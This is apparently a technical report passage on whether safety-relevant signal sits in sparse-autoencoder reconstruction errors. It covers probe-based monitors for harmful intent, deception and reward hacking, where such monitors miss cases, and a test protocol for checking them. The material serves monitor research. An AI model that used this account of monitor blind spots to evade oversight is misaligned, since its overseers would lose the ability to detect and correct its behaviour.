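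*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but the intermediate code is ordinary text instead of a list of latents. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The reader doesn't see whatever the description leaves out, so this method has an unexplained residual too.

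Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors that detect when a model games its task instead of solving it. The monitors are activation probes, Goodfire's term in the Rakuten work for probes that read activations without an SAE. To build them, Goodfire took a difference in means on simple synthetic coding examples, then checked what the resulting direction meant by reading the internet texts that scored highest along it. The probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed.

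OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigations and human responders. In any layered system where a low-compute probe determines what later reviewers see, a filter on the probe's input needs especially careful testing for missed detections.

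## Testing whether safety-relevant signal is in the unexplained residual

A monitor that reads a filtered activation will miss cases if the unexplained residual e contains information the monitor needs. Bricken and colleagues trained one misuse classifier on e alone and another on the latents. The two did about equally well, so these results don't show such a loss.

### Three separate claims

The statement that a safety-relevant signal "is in the residual" can mean three different things:

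- The signal is readable from e, so a probe trained on e can detect the property.
- The signal is missing from the reconstruction, so a probe trained on x̂ detects the property less well than one trained on x.
- The model uses the signal through e, so taking e away changes what the model does about the property.

For example, suppose harmful prompts add 3 units along some direction and harmless prompts add none. The SAE underestimates the strength, so x̂ contains 2 of the units and e contains the other 1. A probe on e separates the prompts perfectly, but so does a probe on x̂, so being able to read the signal from e doesn't mean it is missing from the reconstruction.

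The model's later layers determine whether it uses the unit in e. If they trigger a refusal when the component exceeds 1.5, the model refuses harmful prompts with or without e. If the threshold is 2.5 instead, replacing x with x̂ stops the refusals, even though a monitor reading x̂ would still flag every harmful prompt.

x̂ can also omit a signal that has no effect on the model's answers. If the only direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts has no latent in the dictionary, and no later layer uses it, discarding e would prevent a monitor from telling the prompts apart but leave the model's answers unchanged.

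Which claim matters depends on how the filter is used. If a developer filters a monitor's input, they need to know what is missing from the reconstruction x̂. If they run the model itself on x̂, they need to know what information the model uses from the residual e. If they drop latents to erase dangerous knowledge and then add e back, they should worry if any probe can read that knowledge from e.

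### A test protocol

A developer can test all three claims on one set of labeled prompts:

1. Record the activations at one layer and split each into x̂ and e.
2. Train the same kind of probe on x, x̂ and e. Test all three on held-out prompts of the same kind and on prompts of a new kind.
3. Train fresh probes on half of the new prompts and test them on the other half.
4. Run the model with e removed, then with a random vector of the same length removed instead.
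5. Exchange e between harmful and harmless prompts, then between pairs of harmful prompts.
6. Drop the latents linked to the property while keeping e.

The probes in step 2 need separate tuning because e is shorter than x. If e has 20 percent of x's squared length, a probe on e needs weights about 2.2 times as large to produce scores of the same size, which makes the L2 penalty (on the squared weights) five times as large. Using the same penalty strength for all three probes could make e seem to contain less safety-relevant signal than it does.

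The fresh probes in step 3 help explain a drop in probe performance on new prompts. A probe on x̂ may do badly on these prompts because the signal is missing from x̂, or because the probe learned a direction that works only on familiar prompts. If a fresh probe does as well on x̂ as on x, the signal is still in the reconstruction.

If the signal is missing, comparing probes on the encoder's raw scores with probes on the latents can help locate the loss. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) includes probes on the raw scores, before the TopK rule sets all but 64 of them to zero. These scores are a linear function of x with more entries than x, so they normally keep all its information. If a probe does well on the raw scores but badly on the latents, the TopK rule is responsible for the loss. In that paper, probes on the raw scores and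 on the latents did equally well when they used each entry's highest value across tokens.

Step 4 needs the random vector because any change as large as e may harm the model. The vector should vary along the same directions as real activations, like the control Lee and Heimersheim used.

The vector's length also matters, especially for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their errors are generally large but have little effect on the next-token probabilities. When Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations in the direction of these errors, the output changed little until the shift reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. A developer should therefore test lengths somewhat above and below that of e.

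Step 5 is the most direct test of whether the model uses the content of e. The developer runs the model on a harmful prompt's reconstruction plus a harmless prompt's residual, and vice versa, and counts refusals. The AI Safety Camp grammar test made the same kind of swap with singular and plural sentences. The two prompts should share most of their tokens, such as a harmful request and an instruction to count the words in that request. The developer should also swap the residuals at every token of the request, because later layers can otherwise detect the property from the unchanged tokens.

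Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful prompts normally, 70 percent with residuals from harmless prompts, and 72 percent with residuals from other harmful prompts. Nearly all of the drop then comes from the mismatch between x̂ and e. With 200 prompts in each condition, the 2-point difference is less than half its standard error. If the model instead refused 93 percent with residuals from other harmful prompts, that would be strong evidence that later layers use information in e about whether a prompt is harmful.

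Step 6 tests whether e can sustain the behavior without the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* gives a clear case from one task that required learning from examples in the prompt. Dropping nine latents but keeping e cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while dropping nine random latents with similar activity left average accuracy at 93.6 percent.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

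In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study covering part of this protocol. They trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, even if a jailbreak caused the model to comply.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Smith and colleagues added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a harmful request. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

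The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, including one of harmless prompts that models often wrongly refuse. They also used two jailbreaks and two harmless instructions that were absent from training, such as repeating a harmful request in capital letters.

The table gives the AUC of the probe on raw activations, followed by how much lower the score was for probes trained on reconstructions.

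| Probe | Training | Held-out, same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation (AUC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Gemma Scope reconstruction (loss) | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Reconstruction from an SAE fine-tuned on chats (loss) | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction lost little of what the probe needed on familiar prompts, but the loss on new prompts was about 27 times as large with Gemma Scope and 16 times as large with the fine-tuned SAE. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the filter look harmless.

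Smith and colleagues describe the reconstruction probes as "significantly worse" out of distribution in their summary, but only "slightly worse" in their discussion. Both descriptions are defensible, because an AUC of about 0.95 is still high, but the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one rises from about 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. The difference could be large in practice. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 98 percent of harmful prompts at an AUC of 0.999, and about half at 0.951.

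Probes on a few latents also did worse than the raw probe. A single latent couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 latents could, and they did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts, but they transferred worse than the raw probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They offer four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it. The definition may also depend on the judgment of whoever labeled the data, though it would then be surprising that the raw probe generalized so well.
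- Harmful intent may depend on a few simple concepts that the SAE hasn't learned cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so using few latents doesn't favor the real ones.

They guess that missing directions and signal spread over many concepts both contribute to the loss. Missing directions are the simplest explanation for the loss on full reconstructions, because a probe on x̂ can use every active latent. But a property spread over many concepts could cause the same loss. Suppose harmful intent shifts each of 400 perpendicular coordinates by 0.25, and each coordinate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe that sums all 400 has an AUC of 0.9998, while a probe on any fixed 20 has an AUC of 0.79. Each shift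 is too small for a sparse code to favor, so much of the signal could end up in e.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if part of an activation varies equally along m perpendicular dictionary directions, a TopK code with k active latents captures at most about (k ln m)/m of that part's squared length. For k = 64 and m = 3,584, that is at most about 15 percent. A signal along a single direction survives if it is strong enough to rank among the top k. A related theorem shows that an L1 penalty also suppresses signals spread over many directions.

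Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that probes on a few latents don't test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation into meaningful latents with nothing missing, a probe on a few of them might not generalize better than a probe on the raw activations. Members of the DeepMind team replied that their pessimism about SAEs rested on several disappointing results, and that a large gap on a task as important as detecting harmful intent was still evidence against SAEs.

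This objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction probes. If the reconstruction x̂ missed nothing, e would be zero and a probe on x̂ would match the raw probe exactly. The reconstruction results are therefore better evidence about the filter, though Smith and colleagues include them mainly as a diagnostic.

Even so, the drop of 0.048 may have occurred because the reconstructions of the new prompts lack the signal, or because they contain it along a direction the probe didn't learn. Training fresh probes on the new prompts would show which. The study also doesn't show whether the lost signal affects when Gemma refuses. Testing that would require removing or exchanging e.

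### Deception probes

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behavior in 2025. Smith and colleagues note that linear probes on raw activations again did better than the SAE probes.

In a later comparison, SAE latents kept most of the signal. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of truthful and deceptive answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents.

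They also measured a ceiling for each kind of lie by training a fresh probe on half of the test set and scoring it on the other half, as in step 3 of the protocol. The ceiling probe's input is the activation after a follow-up question asking the model whether its last answer was deceptive. The table gives AUCs for logistic regression.

| Kind of lie | Transferred, raw | Transferred, latents | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, latents |
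|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The transferred probes are a weak test of the filter because the raw probe was no better than guessing on three of the four kinds of lie, which left the SAE almost no performance to lose. The ceilings are more informative because the raw probe succeeds there to some degree. The latents lost at most 0.03 on them. At least at this layer, most of what a linear probe could detect about these lies was also in the latents.

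This is compatible with the harmful-intent study. Smith and colleagues measured how well a probe trained on familiar prompts transferred, while the ceiling measures what a probe can recover when trained on the right data. Both results would make sense if reconstructions kept the signal but made it easier to learn a direction that doesn't transfer. The comparison also slightly favors the SAE, because a probe on latents is more flexible than one on x̂. Moustafa and colleagues tested only one layer with the SAE and didn't run significance tests, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

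The AUCs below 0.5 for denying hazardous knowledge mean that the probe tended to score the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. This effect was much stronger on another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where the raw probe's AUC was 0.13 to 0.14. No filter was involved, so a monitor can fail badly on a new kind of deception even if it keeps all of e.

### What happens when researchers remove the error terms

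A probe can find information in an activation that the model doesn't use, so finding out what the model uses requires an intervention. Researchers who map circuits, the sets of model parts that together produce a behavior, have tested whether a model uses the information in the SAE's error by treating that error as a separate part.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, which are added to that stream. They then built a graph with a node for each latent and one for the whole error vector e at each location.

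To find out how much of the behavior a set of nodes C explains, they replaced all the other nodes with their average values and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, 0 with every node averaged and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

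In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behavior. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance fell severely, and adding more latents didn't fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method to estimate each node's importance. The SAE errors in *Sparse Feature Circuits* made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variance, so even a small residual can matter for the model's performance.

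The disruption alone doesn't prove that e held information about the verb, since random changes of the same size might have done similar damage. The reverse test was clearer. Marks and colleagues left every error node in place and removed only a few important nodes from the circuit, which eliminated the behavior. For this task, the model needed e to perform well, but e alone wasn't enough.

Removing e can also make little difference. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step toward a target and recorded when the output changed fastest. This was typically around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and around step 52 when the target was random. The reconstructions acted much like real activations, apart from a small systematic shift. But the test measures the model's general sensitivity, so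 a rare safety-relevant signal could disappear without changing the result.

Larger circuit studies also attribute a substantial share of the computation to error terms. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of MLP layers instead of reconstructing their own input, so their errors differ from e in the residual stream. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph showing how tokens, latents and errors influence the output.

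They gave each graph two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors, and the replacement score is the share of the final influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In one example graph, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If 20 percent of the input at each step comes from errors, then after two steps only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent traces back to the prompt.

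Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which the model refused. In the attribution graph, latents related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was unclear from the graph how the model had recognized the request. The prompt was unlike typical text, so the dictionary probably represented it badly, as with the new prompts in the harmful-intent study.

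With the error nodes included, the graph's model exactly reproduces the original output on the prompt it was built for. As Shi and colleagues point out, this match includes whatever the error nodes contribute, so it isn't evidence that the latents explain the behavior.

Keeping the unexplained residual, e, also has a risk. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behavior suppressed by clamping latents could return, mainly through e, even while those latents stayed near their set values.

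### Using the residual as an alarm

A monitor can also use e directly. One way is to train a probe on e with labeled examples and use it alongside a probe on x̂. Another is to raise an alarm whenever the norm of e is unusually large. The second approach needs no examples of harm, so it could in principle detect previously unseen attacks, but it assumes that a dictionary trained on ordinary text will reconstruct an attack badly.

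Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the size of e with how surprising the active latents are:

score = ‖e‖²/s + the sum over latents of zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which latent i is active. A latent active on one example in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength to the score, while one active on half the examples adds nothing. Suresh and colleagues use SAEs with an L1 penalty because a TopK SAE always has the same number of active latents, however unusual the input.

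The score flagged successful jailbreaks, but it also rose with typos. In a small model trained on typo-free stories, adding a typo to every word activated nearly 30 percent more latents. Typos in only 5 percent of words cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general-knowledge test from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, so these alarms aren't entirely false. But typos aren't a security threat, and a safety team would have to review those alarms too.

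Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They trained SAEs on activations from about 206,000 safe examples per model and grouped the examples into clusters. For each cluster, they selected a set of latents and slightly adjusted the SAE to reconstruct that cluster's examples well. They scored each new response by the length of the residual left by the nearest cluster's SAE.

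The unsafe test data included requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe examples each method caught at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The Gaussian mixture is a standard statistical model of safe raw activations and needs no SAE. The supervised probe is the only method trained on unsafe examples.

| Model | SAE residual | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
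|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 68.5 | 66.4 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0 | 38.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.1 | 63.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 71.9 | 72.5 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.2 | 62.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 35.9 | 34.3 | 87.6 |

The residual alarm did much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.92, but it was only slightly better than the Gaussian mixture on four models and worse on the other two. Most of its value seems to come from detecting unusual activations, which doesn't require an SAE. This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of x predicts most of the variation in the squared length of e.

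A 5 percent false-alarm rate is also too high for most uses. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and the alarm catches 72 percent of the harmful ones, only 1.4 percent of its alarms will be correct.

The 5 percent rate applies only to harmless text that resembles the training data. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources, a related score based on latents instead of the residual had AUCs between 0.265 and 0.750. The AUC was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so unfamiliar harmless text tended to score as more dangerous than harmful text.

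To correct this, they adjusted the scores separately for each cluster, using 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the new harmless data. The residual alarm then reached AUCs of 0.976 to 0.990. This works because unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text tend to fall into different clusters. But the alarm now depends on labeled examples of harm, which it was meant to work without. The harmless text in the final test also came from the same two sources as the adjustment data, so harmless text from a third source could cause false alarms again.

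A detector based on residual size may also miss harmful requests in ordinary language, because the dictionary may represent them well and leave only a small residual. In the harmful-intent study, the reconstruction lost almost nothing on familiar harmful prompts, so there is little reason to expect unusually large residuals on them.

The length of e is more useful as a warning that the filter may be unreliable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers image classifiers with SAEs, measures how badly the SAE reconstructs each batch and turns steering off when the error is too high. This kept most of the gains where the SAE worked well and, where steering did harm, brought performance back toward that of the unsteered model. A language-model monitor could similarly apply its probe to the raw activations whenever e is unusually long. In a false alarm, the monitor would lose only the filter's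 benefit on that input, and nobody would have to review it.

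## Choosing a dictionary, or a different filter

The contents of the unexplained residual e depend on both the SAE and the prompt. Whoever trains the SAE chooses its training data, width, L0, layer and loss, so a developer who downloads one accepts those choices. The evidence that these choices affect e is clearest for training data.

### Training data

An SAE's training text determines which concepts are common enough to get a latent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. One SAE's text came from the Pile, a general collection of web text, and the other's came from a million chatbot conversations.

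To rebuild the refusal direction, they passed 64 pairs of instructions through each SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the original, even though it used fewer active latents on chat text (57 instead of 75). They also took the latents whose averages differed most and refitted their strengths to match the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to match the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. This gap was hard to predict from the usual metrics, since on chat text the two SAEs explained 75 and 81 percent of the variance.

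The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction often activated on words such as "bomb," while the chat latent activated mostly at the end of harmful requests. A filter that kept the web-text latent might therefore respond to a news report about a bombing. Kissane and colleagues also tested removing each latent's direction from every layer. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

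The SAE's training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one small model, with one SAE per condition. Chat data also helps only partly. In the harmful-intent study, fine-tuning the SAE on chats recovered a small part of the performance the probe lost on new prompts.

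A dictionary trained on general text can also split the refusal direction across several latents. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one such dictionary, trained on a base model and applied to its instruction-tuned version, split the direction into seven latents for styles of speech, such as hedging, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of them promoted "As," the opening word that carried the causal effect. That latent ranked fourth at separating refusals from wrong answers, so a filter that kept the top three would have removed it.

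*Resurrecting the Salmon* tested a narrower domain, with SAEs trained only on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. At layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs. They had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope latents for the same material included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an."

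The medical SAEs left a smaller and less linear residual, which suggests that they had learned many of the medical features that a general dictionary leaves in e. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, though. Training used 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, and the largest SAE had about 7.5 billion weights, so any overlap between training and test text would have helped it.

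Specialized SAEs do worse on text outside their specialty. On the Pile, replacing Qwen's activations with the chat SAE's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.62, compared with 0.28 for the web-text SAE. A specialized SAE is therefore better suited to a steering vector or monitor with a narrow purpose than to a filter that replaces a general-purpose model's activations at every token.

### Width

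A wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts, so it leaves less in e. Kissane and colleagues suggest that enough width might make up for training on general text, but they didn't test this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a very wide SAE, with 2.1 million latents and 64 active per token. The researchers trained it on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with chat versions of the model.

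A wider dictionary also splits each concept into more latents that a developer has to find, and it contains more latents that can look relevant by chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. About 90 percent of the latents stopped being useful, so a dictionary that started with 32 times as many latents as dimensions was left with about 3 times as many. Steering improved, probably because weak and redundant directions no longer interfered. The steering tests covered only one setting, with 40 active latents, and a smaller dictionary without the penalty might have worked as well.

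The width should therefore depend on how the developer uses the latents. If the filter keeps the whole reconstruction, a wide SAE loses less of the original activation. If someone has to select latents from a few dozen examples, a narrower SAE trained on relevant text is easier to work with.

### L0

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that if L0 is too low, the autoencoder learns the wrong latents. Developers often treat the choice of L0 as only a trade-off between a sparse code and an accurate reconstruction.

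For example, suppose features P and Q have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and P is present on 80 percent of the tokens where Q is. The SAE can use only one latent on these tokens. If the latent adds Q alone, the average squared error is 0.8, because it misses P four times out of five. If it adds Q plus 0.8 of P, the error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

so training mixes P into Q's latent. A filter that drops the latent to remove Q then removes most of P too, and steering with it adds P where nobody wanted it. Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite error, in which a latent gains a negative component of the other feature.

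In a simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A developer choosing between them by reconstruction error would have wrongly picked the SAE. Training with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them.

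The paper proposes choosing the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share unwanted components point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest when L0 is right. In the simulations, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 selected this way also gave the best results for probes that use a few latents. The check needs no labels, so a developer can use it to compare SAEs of the same width in a public collection. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

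When training a new SAE, it is safer to start with a high L0 and reduce it. In the simulation, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

### Layer

The choice of layer determines how much of the model's computation comes after the filter. In the Llama-3.2-1B tests, replacing the activation did the most damage at the last layer, which argues against filtering a live model there. (ScopeSAE avoids a fixed choice by selecting a layer for each token.)

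The layer also affects how well a developer can predict the result of dropping several latents at once. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed random subsets of the 16 strongest latents on each prompt, leaving e and everything else in place. They measured a behavior, such as the model's preference for the correct verb, and tried to predict it by adding up the latents' separate effects.

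This sum left less of the variation unexplained at the later layer in eight of nine comparisons. On a copying task in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share fell from 18 percent at layer 8 to 2 percent at layer 24. After a later layer, fewer layers remain in which the effects can interact, but an edit there also has less computation left to influence. The results therefore support choosing a late layer for predictable effects but not for strong ones.

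The effects of steering directions added up much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different layer, and measured accuracy on a difficult knowledge test under 1,024 combinations. Summing the separate effects left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39 percent. A developer who plans to combine several directions should test them together.

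A monitor doesn't alter the model, so none of this applies to it. Its developer can choose the layer where a probe on raw activations works best on held-out data.

### Training loss

The training loss and the sparsity rule affect which features the SAE finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared four kinds of SAE on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time. The most common appeared in about 6 percent of samples, and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Each SAE had the correct width and L0.

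All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which picks the highest scores across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, so the features were recoverable in principle, but the other three recovered almost none. Real features occur in correlated groups, which the simulation left out, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

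A disadvantage of TopK SAEs on real activations is that their features vary more between training runs than those of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found this by comparing SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both SAEs. The L1 penalty, however, makes latents too weak. If a filter depends on a few named latents, the developer should train a second SAE with a different random start and check that similar latents appear. A latent that appears in only one of the two may still be meaningful, but it is a less reliable basis for a filter.

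### What reconstruction scores miss

Reconstruction quality is the easiest way to compare SAEs, but it is a weak guide to whether their latents are useful for steering. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B. For each prompt, they recorded how often the sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the wrong direction of change. On three tasks, this error rate had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a measure of reconstruction error. Its correlation with their own measure, the share of variation that the sum left unexplained, was 0.27 to 0.43.

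Some of that second correlation is expected, since both numbers measure how badly the same sum fails. The study also kept e in place, which removed the most direct way for a poor reconstruction to do harm. FVU therefore still matters for a filter that discards e. A developer whose filter adds e back learns more from testing the intended edits than from comparing reconstruction scores.

### A random dictionary as a control

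If learned concepts are what make a filter work, the filter should get worse when random directions replace the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built three partly random SAEs for comparisons of this kind:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
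- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The editing score in the table measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

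| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored close to the trained one on interpretability, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. But its directions are not purely random, because training can still change them substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. That is a large cosine in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions seldom have a cosine above 0.1.

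The frozen decoder is a stricter control. The trained SAE clearly beat it on reconstruction and editing but not on probing, where the best single latent reached an accuracy of 0.70 with either dictionary. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

A developer can use the frozen decoder to test any of the filters in this report. The random SAE should have the same width, L0 and training data as the real one, and the developer should rerun the whole procedure with it, including selecting latents and tuning strengths. Suppose filtering a steering vector raises its success rate by 6 points with the trained SAE and by 5 points with the random one. At most 1 point is due to learned concepts. The other 5 may still be useful, but they come from something else, such as thresholding or an extra setting to tune. A simpler method might provide them.

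Learned directions did outperform random ones in another test. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random rotations of them, which covered the same space and had the same sum. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the sum of separate effects explained behavior better with the SAE's own directions than with the rotations. On verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2 percent of the variation unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12 percent with the rotations. This supports dropping individual SAE latents rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, but the test only compared directions within the space covered by those latents.

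### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which activations vary most. A PCA filter keeps the first k of them:

x′ = x̄ + the sum, over j from 1 to k, of ((x − x̄) · pⱼ)pⱼ

where x̄ is the average activation. Unlike an SAE, this is a true projection, so a second pass changes nothing. A developer can also calculate exactly how much of a steering vector or a probe's weight vector the filter would remove before running it on any text. But it keeps the same k directions for every token, and these directions usually have no simple meaning.

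PCA is poorly suited to cleaning a steering vector made from few examples because it keeps the directions in which activations vary most, and sampling error is largest along those directions. If the differences between paired examples vary in the same way as activations do, components that account for 90 percent of the variance also account for 90 percent of the squared sampling error.

PCA doesn't reliably preserve rare signals either. A feature that appears on one token in a million adds so little variance that it has almost no influence on which directions PCA keeps. If the feature's direction is unrelated to the kept directions, it retains on average k/n of its squared length, where k is the number of directions kept and n is the total number of dimensions. If it lies entirely along the discarded low-variance directions, PCA removes it.

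### Random projection

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, steer in a larger space that contains no learned concepts. They multiply the activation by a random matrix A with more rows than columns and apply a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. In the larger space, they compute a difference in means d and add it to the activation. They then reverse both steps:

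x′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αd)

where σ is the leaky ReLU and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which undoes the multiplication. When α is 0, this returns x exactly, so there is no unexplained residual.

The method makes the effect of steering depend on the activation rather than removing anything, so it isn't a filter in the usual sense. Reversing the ReLU leaves the added amount unchanged where a coordinate of Ax stays positive, and increases it by a factor of 1/s where the coordinate stays negative.

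Pham and colleagues compared this with a plain difference in means and an SAE-based method on Gemma 2 9B, using 50 multiple-choice questions for each of six behaviors. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, calculated from their results for each behavior.

| Goal | No steering | Plain vector | SAE-based | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage the behavior | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
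| Discourage the behavior | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Random projection beat the SAE-based method on all six behaviors in both directions. It beat the plain vector only at discouraging behaviors, and matched it on average at encouraging them. All three methods used strengths (α) of 1 and 2, but the same α produces edits of different sizes in each method's space, so some of the SAE's disadvantage may come from steering too weakly.

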